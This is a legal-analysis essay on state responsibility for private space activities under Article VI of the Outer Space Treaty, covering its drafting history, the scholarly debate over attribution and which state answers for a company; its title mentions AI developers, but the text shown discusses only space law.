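# State responsibility for private actors under Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty, and whether a similar duty could cover AI developers

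## What the 1967 rule says and how it was agreed

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is the founding agreement of international space law. It bars states from claiming territory in space, putting nuclear weapons in orbit and building military bases on the Moon. Article VI makes each state that has joined the treaty internationally responsible for its "national activities" in space, including private ones, and requires it to authorize private operators and supervise them for as long as they are active. Under general international law, a government is not ordinarily responsible for what private persons do, and few treaties tie it so closely to businesses that it neither owns nor runs. The rule has therefore drawn interest from outside space law, including from people who ask whether states should have a similar duty for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose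 AI models.

### The text of Article VI

Article VI, as printed in the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs' *United Nations Treaties and Principles on Outer Space*, is one paragraph of three sentences. Under the first, states "shall bear international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether those activities "are carried on by governmental agencies or by non-governmental entities". A non-governmental entity is anyone active in space who is not part of a government, such as a company, a university or an amateur radio club. The treaty does not define "national activities", and lawyers have argued over the phrase ever since.

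That opening sentence also makes states responsible "for assuring that national activities are carried out in conformity with" the treaty. Most of the other articles address governments. They forbid states to station weapons of mass destruction in space and require them to avoid harmful contamination of the Moon and other bodies and to pay due regard to the interests of other countries. Under the conformity clause, a government must ensure that every national activity meets these obligations, whoever is flying the spacecraft. Article IX mentions private persons explicitly. It requires a state to consult other governments before it "or its nationals" go ahead with an experiment that could seriously interfere with other countries' work in space.

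The next sentence of Article VI covers only private operators, whose activities "shall require authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". Authorization is permission before the activity starts, and continuing supervision is oversight until it ends, so a government does not meet its duty by issuing a licence alone. The treaty creates no international licensing office and prescribes no form of licence. Dembling and Arons (1967), in *The Evolution of the Outer Space Treaty*, conceded that both terms were open to different interpretations, but thought that the sentence called for at least some licensing and for rules that the government actually enforced. They also concluded that strictly private, unregulated activity in space would be unlawful even if private activity became commonplace, though this mattered little at the time. The treaty does not specify which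 government is the "appropriate" one, a question with its own literature.

The last sentence of Article VI deals with international organizations, through which several states run satellites or rockets together. When such an organization operates in space, both it and those of its members that have joined the treaty are responsible for complying with the treaty, so these states cannot avoid their obligations by acting through the organization.

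### Responsibility, attribution and due diligence

"International responsibility" is a technical term for the legal consequences a state faces when it commits an internationally wrongful act. The state must stop the act and make good the injury. The standard account of when this happens is a set of articles completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts for codifying international law. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments rely on them heavily. A state commits a wrongful act when conduct is attributable to it, meaning that the law treats the conduct as the state's own, and that conduct breaches an obligation the state owes.

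For private persons, the difficulty is nearly always attribution. The Commission starts from the principle that a state acts through its organs, such as ministries, courts, armed forces or a national space agency (article 4). Private conduct is attributed to the state only in particular circumstances. A state is responsible for the conduct of a private body that its law has empowered to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm running a prison, so long as the body is acting in that capacity (article 5). It is also responsible for the conduct of people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control (article 8), and for conduct that it later acknowledges and adopts as its own (article 11). Holding a government licence is not one of these circumstances, so under the general rules a licensed airline, chemical works or telephone company remains a private actor, and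 its misdeeds are not attributed to the state.

A state can still be at fault over private conduct, because many rules of international law oblige a government to take reasonable measures to stop others from doing harm. Lawyers call this a duty of due diligence. The state answers for its own failure to act, so a government that made a proper effort has kept its obligation even if the harm occurred anyway.

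In its 1980 judgment on the American embassy in Tehran, the International Court of Justice distinguished between a state's responsibility for private acts attributed to it and its responsibility for failing to prevent or stop such acts. The court held that the militants who stormed the embassy in November 1979 were not acting for Iran at the time, but that Iran had breached its own duty to protect the embassy because its authorities did nothing to prevent or end the attack. The occupation became an act of the Iranian state when Ayatollah Khomeini and other Iranian authorities approved it and decided to prolong it.

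All of this is the default position, and states may agree on something else. Under Article 55, the Commission's articles give way to any special rule on when a state is responsible or what follows from its responsibility. According to Pedrazzi (2008), in *Outer Space, Liability for Damage*, the prevailing view is that Article VI is such a rule, because it automatically attributes all private space activities to the national state. He also records a dissent by "at least one scholar", citing his own work, which holds that the state answers only for its own duties to authorize and supervise. In principle, the difference is large. If a company broke the treaty, a state that had authorized and supervised it flawlessly would still be responsible on the prevailing view, but would have a complete defence on the dissenting one.

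### Liability for damage

Responsibility under Article VI is easily confused with liability under Article VII, partly because several languages use the same word for both. Liability in the space treaties is a duty to pay for damage, and it falls on the launching state even without a breach of law. A launching state is any state that launches an object or procures its launch, or whose territory or facility is used for the launch. If a properly licensed rocket stage falls on a farmhouse abroad, the launching state owes compensation even if nobody broke a rule. If a satellite carrying a nuclear weapon orbits the Earth without causing damage, no compensation is due, but the treaty has been breached and responsibility follows from that breach.

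Article VII is brief, and during drafting nobody was sure how strict it was. India's delegate would accept the words "internationally liable" only if they meant "absolutely" liable. According to Dembling and Arons, others pointed out that negotiators were still refining that idea for a separate treaty, and the drafters left the question to that treaty.

Pedrazzi sets out the two standards in that separate treaty, the Liability Convention of 1972. A launching state is absolutely liable for damage on the surface of the Earth or to aircraft in flight, so the victim's government need not prove that anyone was careless. The launching state escapes liability only to the extent that it can show gross negligence or intent on the claimant's side, and it loses even that defence if the damage came from activities that violated international law. For damage elsewhere to another state's spacecraft, or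 to people or property aboard it, the launching state is liable only if the damage was due to its own fault or that of persons for whom it is responsible. The standards differ because people on the ground are bystanders, while satellite operators have accepted the risks of orbit. For the same reason, the Convention does not protect the launching state's own nationals or foreigners taking part in the operation.

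If several states count as launching states for the same object, the injured state may claim the full sum from any of them, and they divide the cost among themselves afterwards. The claims procedure is weaker than the liability rule. Victims cannot start it themselves; a government has to take up the case through diplomatic channels. If talks fail, either side can have a claims commission set up, but its award is only a recommendation unless both sides have agreed beforehand to be bound by it.

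Neither Article VII nor the Convention is expressly linked to Article VI. The state that must supervise a satellite company is often also the state that must pay when the company's satellite hits something, but the texts use different tests to identify them.

### From a Soviet ban to a common text, 1962–1963

Article VI grew out of a dispute over whether private companies should be in space at all. At the first session of the Legal Sub-Committee of the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, held in Geneva in 1962, the Soviet Union proposed nine principles for the exploration and use of space. The catalogue entry for the United Nations' *Declaration of the basic principles governing the activities of States* (1962) dates the proposal to 6 June, and the United Nations' *Report of the Legal Sub-Committee on the Work of Its First Session* (1962) reproduces the principles. The seventh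 required all activities in space to be carried out "solely and exclusively by States". As a socialist state, the Soviet Union had no private companies to exclude, so this ban would not have restricted it. Another principle would have outlawed the use of satellites to gather intelligence over foreign territory.

The United States would have lost a good deal from it. The American telephone company AT&T had built a communications satellite, Telstar, and was paying NASA to launch it. NASA did so on 10 July 1962, three weeks after the session closed, and Telstar was soon relaying live television across the Atlantic. On 31 August President Kennedy signed the Communications Satellite Act, which provided for a private corporation, soon known as Comsat, to own and run the American part of a worldwide satellite network under federal regulation. On 10 September the Soviet representative laid a draft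 declaration of principles before the full Committee, according to the United Nations report of that session.

The two governments were closer on responsibility for launches. In Geneva, the United States had offered its own proposal on accidents. According to the United Nations report, states and international organizations responsible for a launch would be liable for damage without proof of fault, and the International Court of Justice would have jurisdiction over disputes about the rules. A fuller American draft followed in December 1962. The Space Studies Institute's *SPS International Agreements* summarizes it as saying that a launcher would "bear international responsibility for the launching" as well as liability for damage on the Earth or in the air. The United States thus had no objection in principle to states answering for launches, but it objected to a rule that only states could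 go into space.

The Committee had agreed to work without votes, so either of the two space powers could block the other. The 1962 Geneva session ended without agreement on any proposal. By April 1963 the Committee had five drafts from four states, according to the Space Studies Institute. One was a revised Soviet text. NZPA-Reuter's *Russia Proposes World Space Pact*, a dispatch from the day the text appeared, says the chief Soviet delegate, Nikolai Fedorenko, told reporters that the two powers had begun talks on space law.

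That summer, Cleveland and Meeker advised Secretary of State Dean Rusk in *Further Approach to Soviets on Outer Space Legal Questions* that the talks on a nuclear test ban and the breach between Moscow and Beijing had improved the chances of a deal. They also worried that if the United States held back, the Austrian chairman of the Committee might propose compromises that did not suit American interests. Rusk approved the approach, and the Declaration of Legal Principles, a resolution that the General Assembly adopted unanimously on 13 December 1963, included parts of the paper that the Americans had prepared for it.

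Paragraph 5 of the Declaration contains substantially the same rule as Article VI. The Soviet Union gave up its proposed ban on private activity, and the United States accepted that such activity would need a government's authorization and continuing supervision, with states bearing international responsibility for national activities, whether governmental or private. Pedrazzi describes this as a compromise between American support for free private use and Soviet opposition to any private use. Other paragraphs take a similar approach. Paragraph 6, in the text held by The World and Japan Database (1963), already contained the duty to consult over potentially harmful experiments planned by a state "or its nationals". Under paragraph 7, the state that registers a space object keeps jurisdiction and control over it.

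The Declaration was a General Assembly resolution, and such resolutions do not bind states as treaties do. Dembling and Arons valued it as evidence of what governments took the customary law to be. States had to write the bargain into a treaty to make it a firm obligation.

### The drafting of 1966

The race to the Moon prompted the push for a treaty. In May 1966 President Johnson called for an agreement before astronauts landed there, and on 16 June the United States and the Soviet Union each submitted a draft. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet draft covered all of outer space and included more of the 1963 principles. Austria's delegate pointed out this difference in the debate on 13 July, according to the United Nations summary record. The American draft omitted, among other things, the paragraph on private operators.

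The American delegation soon accepted the wider Soviet scope for the treaty as a whole and asked for only one change to Article VI. The Soviet draft used the phrase "non-governmental bodies corporate", and the Americans preferred "non-governmental entities", the wording of 1963, because "corporate" did not describe every possible private actor. The Soviet delegate agreed, which ended debate on the first two sentences, according to Dembling and Arons. In their account, the article came almost verbatim from the Soviet draft, which was based on paragraph 5 of the Declaration.

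Both men were lawyers at NASA, Dembling its general counsel, and they wrote within months of the events, using the official summary records. They are a strong source on who proposed what and when, but a weaker one on what the words meant to the other side, because they were American officials, though writing in a personal capacity. Later lawyers' interpretations of this short debate are part of the dispute over attribution.

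The clause on international organizations took far more effort. It was unclear whether an organization could join the treaty, whether it could owe duties separately from its members, and whether a state that had refused to join could be bound through its membership of an organization that had joined. The earlier declaration was non-binding and could leave these questions open, but the treaty had to address them. The Soviet delegation refused either to exempt organizations from responsibility or to put them on an equal footing with states. It also rejected any change to the clause, so the delegates kept the wording and dealt with part of the problem in a new Article XIII, under which states settle practical questions with the organization or with its members. Dembling and Arons inferred that a state working through an organization has to use its best efforts to make the organization comply,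 and that a state without the votes to do so might have to dissociate itself from the offending activity or even resign.

The working group that prepared the texts met from 27 July to 3 August 1966, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), and accepted Article VI on 1 August. On the afternoon the group finished, the chairman told the Sub-Committee that many other articles were still open (United Nations, 1966). The two powers settled the remaining disputes in private by 8 December. These were over military equipment on the Moon, access to stations there and the reporting of space activities, and none involved private companies. The General Assembly endorsed the treaty on 19 December 1966. It opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force on 10 October.

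### What each side gained

The agreement benefited the United States because companies could own and operate satellites, and no other government could call their presence in space unlawful merely because they were private. It required little change, since federal agencies already authorized and regulated Comsat under American statutes. Dembling and Arons cite Comsat as the "obvious example" of what the sentence on authorization covered, and it is the only company they cite.

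The treaty gave the Soviet Union a government to deal with for every private satellite. In a passage quoted in Jack Wright Nelson's *129 Words and the Weight of Worlds* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), the Soviet jurists Gennady Zhukov and Yuri Kolosov later wrote that whether a country lets private companies into space is its own internal affair, but that international cooperation has to run between states, not "between states and private businessmen". Nelson goes further and calls the outcome a posthumous Soviet victory, because the treaty turned every American private venture into something close to government activity for purposes of international responsibility. That reasoning holds only if private acts count as the state's own, and calling the outcome a victory also understates the Soviet concession, since Moscow gave up its opening demand.

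Few private companies operated in space when the two powers made this bargain. AT&T had flown Telstar and one successor, and Comsat had put up its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965. These companies bought their launches from NASA, so no private satellite could launch without a government's direct help, and supervising them took little extra effort. Rockets launched by private companies became important much later, over roughly the two decades before 2008, according to Pedrazzi. In 2025, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a rocket went up every 28 hours, and commercial providers accounted for 70 percent of launches.

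## Whether a company's act in space counts as the state's own

When a company breaks the Outer Space Treaty, lawyers disagree about what its government has done wrong. Most accept the attribution reading, under which Article VI makes the company's act the state's own. Under the own-conduct reading, the state answers for a private mission only if it failed to authorize or supervise the mission, or if the general rules of attribution already tie the company to the government. No international court has ruled on the question.

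Bin Cheng, a professor of air and space law in London, set out the standard version of the attribution reading, under which a company's act in space counts as the state's own, in a 1998 article. Curtis Schmeichel, a diplomat who has headed Canada's delegation to the UN's legal subcommittee on outer space, argued against it in a 2010 book. In *Interpretation as Creation* (2025), Stotler compares the two arguments and calls Schmeichel's the most formidable challenge to Cheng's reading.

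### Cheng's case for attribution

Cheng read the first sentence of Article VI as making a state responsible for private space activity itself, as well as for ensuring that it complies with the treaty. The sentence says that states bear responsibility for national activities, including those of non-governmental entities, "and for assuring" that national activities conform to the treaty. Many treaties require states to assure or ensure that private persons comply, and Cheng noted that such clauses normally create only a duty of due diligence. An international tribunal later took the same view of a duty "to ensure" compliance in a 2011 opinion on seabed mining. If the drafters of Article VI had wanted only a duty of due diligence, the clause on assuring would have been enough, but they put a separate clause on responsibility for national activities before it and joined the two with "and".

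Cheng also argued that a narrower reading would make the clause superfluous. If "national activities" meant only the state's activities, including any that a private contractor performs under government direction, the clause would restate general international law, which already attributes such a contractor's work to the state. The 1998 article asserts without explanation that the phrase must cover more than official activities. Stotler finds the reason in an essay that Cheng published a year earlier.

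Cheng therefore took "national activities" to include any space activity that a state has the legal authority to control, unless another state has a stronger claim to control it. He called the rule "almost revolutionary". Robison's *Changing Responsibility for a Changing Environment* (2020) quotes his explanation that, under the rule, the state is directly responsible for a company's breach of the treaty "as if it were a breach by the State itself".

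The negotiating history gives Cheng some support. The Soviet Union had wanted to ban private activity but gave way in 1963. According to a summary of the committee's records that Robison reproduces, it was willing to consider admitting private companies if the appropriate state controlled their activity and "would bear international responsibility for it". Here "it" refers to the private activity, not to how well a government supervises it. Manfred Lachs, the Polish jurist who chaired the Legal Sub-Committee during the drafting, wrote in 1972 that the principle "removes all doubts concerning imputability", an older word for attribution. But he also described a duty to take "appropriate steps" to make private operators obey the law, which is due diligence language.

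Cheng then turned to the Moon Agreement, which the UN General Assembly adopted without a vote in December 1979. Article 14(1) of that agreement largely repeats Article VI but refers to non-governmental entities "under their jurisdiction". Cheng inferred that states understood national activities to include any private activity they had the power to regulate. The inference is weak because the phrase "under their jurisdiction" appears in the agreement's sentence on supervision, while its sentence on responsibility, like Article VI, does not define "national activities". The agreement also has few parties, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

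In 2019, Frans von der Dunk, another space lawyer, added more recent examples of state practice. He cited a 2013 General Assembly resolution on national space legislation, under which states should authorize and supervise nearly every space activity in their jurisdiction, and national laws that take the same approach. New Zealand, for instance, requires permits for certain launches overseas. In *Democracy's Final Frontier*, a master's thesis at McGill University, McDonald (2025) lists eleven national laws and argues that Article VI now binds every state as customary law. One is from Liechtenstein, which has not joined the treaty but whose space act took effect in January 2024.

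These laws show that governments think they must regulate private missions widely, but not why they think so. A government may license its companies because it expects to answer for everything they do, or only because the second sentence of Article VI requires it to authorize and supervise them, which it does on both readings. It would be stronger evidence if a government accepted responsibility for a company's breach even though it had supervised the company properly. Neither von der Dunk's examples, as Stotler reports them, nor McDonald's list of laws includes such a case.

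### The case for the state's own conduct

Schmeichel's main complaint was that space lawyers rarely explain which method they use to interpret Article VI. He found that several early authorities had been more cautious than Cheng. Dembling, the NASA lawyer who recorded the negotiations, did not describe the article as a rule of attribution, and the British jurist C. W. Jenks deliberately stopped short of doing so. Ed Frankle, also of NASA, defined national activities so narrowly that a state would answer only for private activities it in fact controlled. Schmeichel considered Lachs vague, which is hard to reconcile with the sentence about imputability.

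*Responsibility in Space Law*, a set of short statements by Cesari, Hobe and Mosteshar from the International Institute of Space Law, introduces the subject to general readers. Mosteshar writes that the acts of non-governmental entities "are attributed to the State" but gives no argument for this. Hobe describes Article VI in terms of the duty to authorize and supervise and does not mention attribution.

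Schmeichel took the ordinary meaning of "national activities" in Article VI to be "activities of the nation". Article II prohibits "national appropriation" of space, and he read "national" there as referring to acts of the state. Article IX concerns an experiment planned by a state "or its nationals", so the drafters used a different word when they meant private citizens. He found no evidence that "national" in Article VI was meant to cover every activity under a state's jurisdiction. On his reading, a private mission is a national activity only if general international law would attribute it to the state anyway.

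Steven Bartz, an American lawyer, extended this argument from the phrase to the structure of the article, as Nelson's essay on Völkerrechtsblog explains. The first sentence, on responsibility and conformity with the treaty, concerns "national activities", while the second, on authorization and supervision, concerns the "activities of non-governmental entities", without the word "national". Bartz infers that states are responsible for activities that are truly national and must make those conform to the treaty, while for other private activities they have only the procedural duties to authorize and supervise. Nelson counts one appearance of "national activities" in Article VI, but there are two. Both are in the first sentence, so the contrast remains. Bartz's *In the Heavens as It Is on Earth* (2026) also calls American private missions "non-national activities" and suggests that federalism,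 the division of power between Washington and the fifty states, may help the country to supervise them.

Schmeichel also thought that a treaty meant to set out basic principles was an unlikely place for a dramatic departure from the general law of responsibility. The drafting record contains very little discussion of Article VI's first sentence, and he supposed that governments would have discussed it more if they were about to accept blame for every private spacecraft. He added that the general rules are adequate for identifying the private conduct for which a state should answer.

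### Testing the readings under the Vienna Convention

The 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties contains the standard rules of interpretation. The Outer Space Treaty is two years older, but lawyers apply the Convention's rules to earlier treaties because those rules largely restate customary law. Under Article 31, an interpreter must give words their ordinary meaning, in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose, and take account of later practice that shows the parties' agreement on what the words mean. Under Article 32, the interpreter may consult the drafting record and the circumstances of the negotiations as supplementary means, chiefly to confirm a meaning or resolve an ambiguity.

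The first sentence plainly implies that non-governmental entities can carry on national activities, but its ordinary meaning does not settle whether everything they do in space is a national activity or only what they do for the government. Cheng's argument about superfluous words is weaker than it seems, because restating an existing rule can be useful. The International Law Commission did not finish its articles on state responsibility until 2001, and in 1967 two governments that distrusted each other might well have wanted it in writing that neither could avoid responsibility by using a contractor. The second sentence would also create a new duty whatever the first one meant, so the article as a whole would still add to existing law.

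Schmeichel's reading has its own difficulty with the word "assuring". People assure the conduct of others, and it is odd to require a state to assure that its own activities conform to the treaty when the rest of the treaty already binds it directly. The clause makes better sense if "national activities" include those of people whom the government must make comply with the treaty.

The comparison with other articles is also inconclusive. Schmeichel cites the mention of "nationals" in Article IX to show that "national" means something else, but Robison observes that the same wording could support reading "national activities" as the activities of a state's nationals. The drafters also had private persons in mind in Article VI, since they named non-governmental entities in the responsibility clause itself. Bartz's contrast between the two sentences depends on careful drafting, and Nelson doubts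 that the treaty was drafted very carefully. Article VI refers to "international organizations" and Article XIII to "international intergovernmental organizations", and he is sure that nobody intended a difference. He also suggests that the ambiguity may have been deliberate, allowing the two powers to sign one text while reading it differently.

McDonald argues from the treaty's purpose, citing Article I, which requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries. Companies have commercial aims, the treaty does not bind them directly, and a state that answers for their breaches has a reason to stop them. Schmeichel's point that a treaty of principles is modest is weaker, because the drafters were willing to create new rules in a few words. The same treaty prohibits states from claiming territory on the Moon and makes launching states liable for damage.

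How one reads the drafting record depends on where one starts. Schmeichel looked mainly at the brief exchanges on the first sentence, and according to Stotler he did not consider the earlier papers on the Soviet-American deadlock. He may have left them out on principle, since he distrusted preparatory work and quoted a warning that it is "highly treacherous". Drawing on the treaty scholar Richard Gardiner, Stotler replies that the Vienna rules give guidance on priorities and are not rigid. Interpreters can also still use traditional maxims, such as the one about superfluous words. The deadlock offers another explanation for the silence of 1966, which is that the delegates had little to discuss because they were copying a bargain they had struck three years before.

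A judgment issued nine years after Cheng's article gives Schmeichel's reading some support. In its 2007 ruling on genocide in Bosnia, the International Court of Justice held that the same rules of attribution apply to every kind of wrongful act unless there is a "clearly expressed" special rule. McDonald calls this an exceptionally high threshold and says such special rules are rare, but she believes Article VI meets it. However, lawyers have argued for decades over whether Article VI contains such a rule, which counts against its being clearly expressed. On the other hand, few treaties mention private entities in the same clause that makes the state responsible.

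The attribution reading is the better one, though a government that stood to lose from it would have a respectable case against it. The responsibility clause names private entities, the clause on assuring fits Cheng's reading better, and the Soviet condition of 1963 made the state responsible for the private activity. Schmeichel shows that the drafters left their meaning unclear, but offers little evidence that anyone in the 1960s held the view he attributes to them. Stotler concludes instead that both readings appear to be correct, although they contradict each other, and that choosing between them involves policy as well as law.

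### One breach under three kinds of supervision

An example shows why the choice matters. A company lands a probe on the Moon and releases live microbes at a site where other countries are studying ancient ice. Assume that this is harmful contamination, which Article IX requires states to avoid, and that it injures nobody and damages no property, so liability is not at issue. The company's home government neither owns the company nor gives it instructions.

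**The mission had no licence.** If the home country has no licensing law, both readings put it in breach for failing to require authorization. The attribution reading also treats the contamination of the Moon as the country's own act, so other governments need only show that it happened. On the own-conduct reading, they must also show that a licensing system would have prevented the contamination before they can claim redress for it. That would be easy if any competent inspector would have found the microbes. The own-conduct reading helps the home country more if it had a sound law and enforced it, but the company evaded it by launching in secret abroad. The country could then argue that it had required authorization, as Article VI demands, and that only the company had done wrong.

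**The mission had a licence, but the government supervised it carelessly.** The licence required the company to sterilize the probe, but nobody checked that it did. The state is again in breach on both readings, because Article VI requires continuing supervision as well as permission. Only the own-conduct reading, however, requires a foreign government to prove that the supervision was careless, and most of the evidence for that is in the licensing state's files.

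The government licensed the mission and supervised it carefully. Inspectors tested the probe, sealed it and followed the flight, but an employee had smuggled the microbes aboard after the final test. On the attribution reading, the company's act counts as the state's own, so the state is responsible for the contamination however careful it was. On the own-conduct reading, the state answers only for its own supervision, so it has broken no obligation. Nor has the company broken the treaty, which binds states, not companies. Other governments would therefore have no claim under the treaty against anyone, although the company's home state could still punish it under domestic law.

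The readings therefore differ most when the government fulfilled its own duties. McDonald's thesis narrows this gap. She supports attribution but holds that a state cannot be responsible for what it could not have prevented, because international law does not require the impossible. Her example is Swarm Technologies, an American company that had four small satellites launched from India after the American communications regulator refused permission. She argues that the United States would not have been responsible if Swarm had breached the treaty.

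That limit suits the duty to assure conformity better than it suits attribution. When a soldier disobeys orders while on duty, his act is still the state's, whether or not the ministry could have stopped him. If companies' acts in space are the state's own, the same should be true of them. Even if McDonald is right, careful supervision does not show that prevention was impossible. Another inspection on the morning of the launch might have found the microbes, so prevention was possible even though reasonable care did not require that inspection. The state would still be responsible in that situation under the attribution reading, but not under the own-conduct reading.

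The choice of reading may also determine who pays for a collision in orbit, because a launching state is liable for the fault of "persons for whom it is responsible". A careless satellite operator easily counts as such a person on the attribution reading, but on the own-conduct reading, a launching state that had supervised the operator well could argue that it was not responsible for the operator's carelessness. The dispute is more likely to arise from a collision between two commercial satellites than from microbes on the Moon.

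### Whether the two readings converge

Nelson thinks the readings would mostly produce the same results in practice. He reasons that a government cannot lawfully authorize a company to do what the treaty forbids the government itself to do. If the government supervises properly, it should detect a forbidden activity, and if it misses one, other states can accuse it of failing to supervise. He adds that authorizing and supervising a company could themselves make the company's conduct attributable to the state under the general rules. In his example, an arms manufacturer tests weapons on the Moon, which Article IV prohibits. Whether its government licensed the tests or failed to notice them, the government may well be responsible on either reading.

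The example is sound, but it covers only bad licences and missed supervision, not a government that issued a proper licence, supervised the company carefully and was deceived. Nelson treats a failure to detect as grounds for an accusation. A careful government could answer that accusation on the own-conduct reading but not on the attribution reading.

His suggestion that supervision could lead to attribution is doubtful as well. Under the general rules, a state must direct or control the conduct, and courts have set a high standard for this. In 1986 the International Court of Justice refused to attribute all the acts of the contra rebels in Nicaragua to the United States, even though it had heavily subsidized them and supported them in other ways. A regulator that approves a flight plan and reads telemetry has less control over a company than the United States had over the contras.

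Bartz's version of the own-conduct reading also leaves a wider gap than Nelson acknowledges. If the duty to conform to the treaty does not extend to purely private missions, it is unclear why a government could not openly license a forbidden activity. On this view, Article VI would require only that the government authorize and supervise the mission, and it could do both. Nelson's claim that such a licence would be unlawful depends on the treaty's prohibitions applying to what a state permits as well as what it does. Many lawyers would accept that, but on Bartz's reading they could not base it on the duty to conform, which is the most obvious text to support it.

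In a comment under Nelson's essay, Márquez Carrasco proposes reconciling the competing positions through due diligence, with states meeting their duty by making companies carry out their own checks. Nelson finds this helpful for describing how supervision works in layers. It does not remove the disagreement, because a government that has been careful has met a duty of due diligence. The positions can fairly be said to converge in routine cases, where the breach points to some lapse by the regulator, but not where there was no lapse or where a foreign government cannot prove one.

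### What each reading would cost

The main objection to the own-conduct reading is that if private missions are not national activities, states need not ensure that they comply with the treaty. Nelson cites a Canadian government brief according to which non-state actors now lead more than 70 percent of space activities, so the treaty's rules could end up governing mainly military satellites and scientific missions. Supporters of the reading can answer that a launching state still has to pay for damage, which gives it a financial reason to regulate. But liability gives no remedy for a weapon placed in orbit that never goes off, contamination that damages nobody's property, or a claim to own part of the Moon, all of which the treaty is meant to prevent.

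Critics of the attribution reading object that it lets companies help make international law. Customary law develops from what states do in the belief that the law permits or requires it. Melissa Durkee, an American law professor, argued in 2019 that if a company's conduct in space is the state's conduct, it can also count as state practice. On her argument, if a company announces that it may sell the lunar ice it has mined, sells some, and hears no objection from its government, the government has implicitly accepted the company's legal view and the sale becomes a precedent. She calls this "attributed lawmaking".

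Stotler thinks SpaceX, which operates several thousand Starlink satellites, may already be shaping what counts as reasonable care in orbit through its decisions about acceptable risk. In December 2021 China complained to the United Nations that Starlink satellites had come close to its space station and endangered the crew. McDonald sees a democratic problem with companies shaping such standards, because they do not represent the public, the treaty does not bind them, and a few spacefaring countries host most of them. She contrasts this with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications, which openly admits companies as non-voting members.

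The objection is serious, but it does not follow directly from Article VI, which assigns responsibility and need not also decide whose conduct makes law. To make law, practice must be accompanied by some belief about the law, and a company cannot supply that belief for a government that has said nothing. Companies also influence the law under the own-conduct reading, since governments write licensing rules in response to what companies want to do, and those rules are undisputedly state practice. Durkee's point is strongest where a government knows that its companies are acting on a contested legal view and prefers to let them act first.

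Attribution also matters under the law of neutrality, which governs countries that stay out of a war. That law has traditionally restricted what a neutral government may supply to the fighting parties more tightly than what private traders may sell them. Gutzman (*Air Force Law Review*, 2019) argues that attribution removes this distinction in space, so a company that provides satellite services to a country at war risks having its own state treated as a party to the war. The risk became more concrete when Starlink began to serve Ukraine's armed forces. In October 2022 a Russian diplomat, Konstantin Vorontsov, told a UN committee that such use of commercial satellites amounted to indirect participation in the conflict and that the satellites "may become a legitimate target for retaliation".

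Whether Article VI has this effect depends on how far its rule extends. McDonald treats it as a special rule for compliance with the Outer Space Treaty, which would mean it doesn't decide whether a country is neutral. But Article III requires states to conduct their activities in space in accordance with international law generally, so a lawyer could argue that this includes the law of neutrality. Stotler calls his own argument on the subject highly speculative and offers it as a reason to reconsider Schmeichel's reading, which would keep space law and the law of neutrality separate.

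Attribution may also make governments slow to permit new kinds of mission. Stotler cites a 2016 speech in which Brian Egan, then legal adviser to the State Department, alluded to worries about authorization, supervision and responsibility when discussing unfamiliar private activities. The rule is meant to encourage some of that caution, since a government that expects to answer for a mission has a reason to understand it first. The own-conduct reading would remove only part of the delay, because the duty to authorize and supervise would remain.

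Robison, a US Air Force lawyer, objects that blanket responsibility has become unfair. He concedes that the traditional interpretation is not invalid and that it worked while governments ran or closely directed most activity in space. Companies now raise their own money and operate across borders, and he sees no reason why their acts in space should automatically count as a state's when their acts on Earth do not. He would attribute a mission to whichever governments actually controlled it, using the International Law Commission's test of instructions, direction or control, and have states make the change through their national laws.

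Robison's example is Planetary Resources, an American company that planned to mine asteroids and received a large investment from the government of Luxembourg. Under the traditional approach, the United States has to license the company and answer for its mistakes, while Luxembourg shares the profits. Robison hopes that a control test would relieve the United States and prevent Luxembourg from escaping responsibility altogether. But the test might well relieve both governments, because an investment does not by itself give a government control over a mission. The test did not make the United States responsible for all the acts of rebels it financed, so it would be hard to satisfy against a shareholder. A country harmed by the company would then bear the loss, even though it had neither licensed the company nor profited from it. Robison gives most of his attention to fairness between the two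 sponsoring governments, but that has to be weighed against fairness to the harmed country.

Robison is more persuasive about companies with no obvious home country. Sea Launch, which launched rockets from a floating platform, was a Cayman Islands company with partners from the United States, Russia, Norway and Ukraine. By his count, the usual tests could make all four countries answer for its launches, along with the customer's country and possibly the United Kingdom, regardless of what each had contributed to the flight.

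## Which state must answer for which company

The Outer Space Treaty has no rule for choosing among the countries with ties to a company like Sea Launch. It connects states to space activities in several ways without ranking them. Article VI covers the "national" and "appropriate" states, Article VII covers the launching states, and Article VIII covers the state of registry, which carries an object on its register and keeps jurisdiction and control over it in space.

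One government often fills all of these roles, as the United States does when an American company launches its satellite from Florida and runs it from California. When the company, the launch pad and the control room are in different countries, the roles can fall to different governments. But under the Registration Convention of 1975, only a launching state may register an object, and if there are several launching states, they must agree on which of them will register it.

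### What makes an activity "national"

In *Scoping National Space Law*, von der Dunk (2019) sorts the academic proposals into three groups. One is a nationality test, which makes a state answer for its citizens and for companies incorporated under its law, wherever they work. Incorporation is easy to check, but a company can obtain it for a fee. The test also does not cover foreigners who run satellites from the state's territory, even though its inspectors could easily reach them there.

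Other lawyers would make a state responsible for any activity that could also make it liable as a launching state. The government that pays for accidents would then have the duty to prevent them. But a satellite may operate for fifteen years after launch, and a country whose only connection to it is the launch site has little control over a foreign operator during that time.

Von der Dunk prefers a jurisdiction test, which makes a state responsible for every private activity within its legal power. That power covers its territory, its nationals abroad, and ships and aircraft on its register, which lawyers treat as quasi-territory. A state is therefore responsible for a company that is incorporated there or operates from its territory. Pedrazzi takes a similar view and accepts that several states may therefore be responsible for one private activity.

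Most spacecraft have nobody on board, so it is hard to say where the activity happens. In *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), von der Dunk pointed out that the activity is, strictly speaking, what a person does at a console on the ground, although it matters because of what then happens in orbit. Article II bars claims of sovereignty, so states may not legislate for space as if it were their territory. But the console is in some country, and that country's ordinary law applies to the person using it. The place of control is therefore a territorial link, and a very useful one for uncrewed satellites. Registration also gives the registering state jurisdiction over the object itself, which von der Dunk thinks matters mainly for crewed missions. It is less settled whether registration alone makes an activity national. Pedrazzi thinks it does, while von der Dunk considers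 it arguable.

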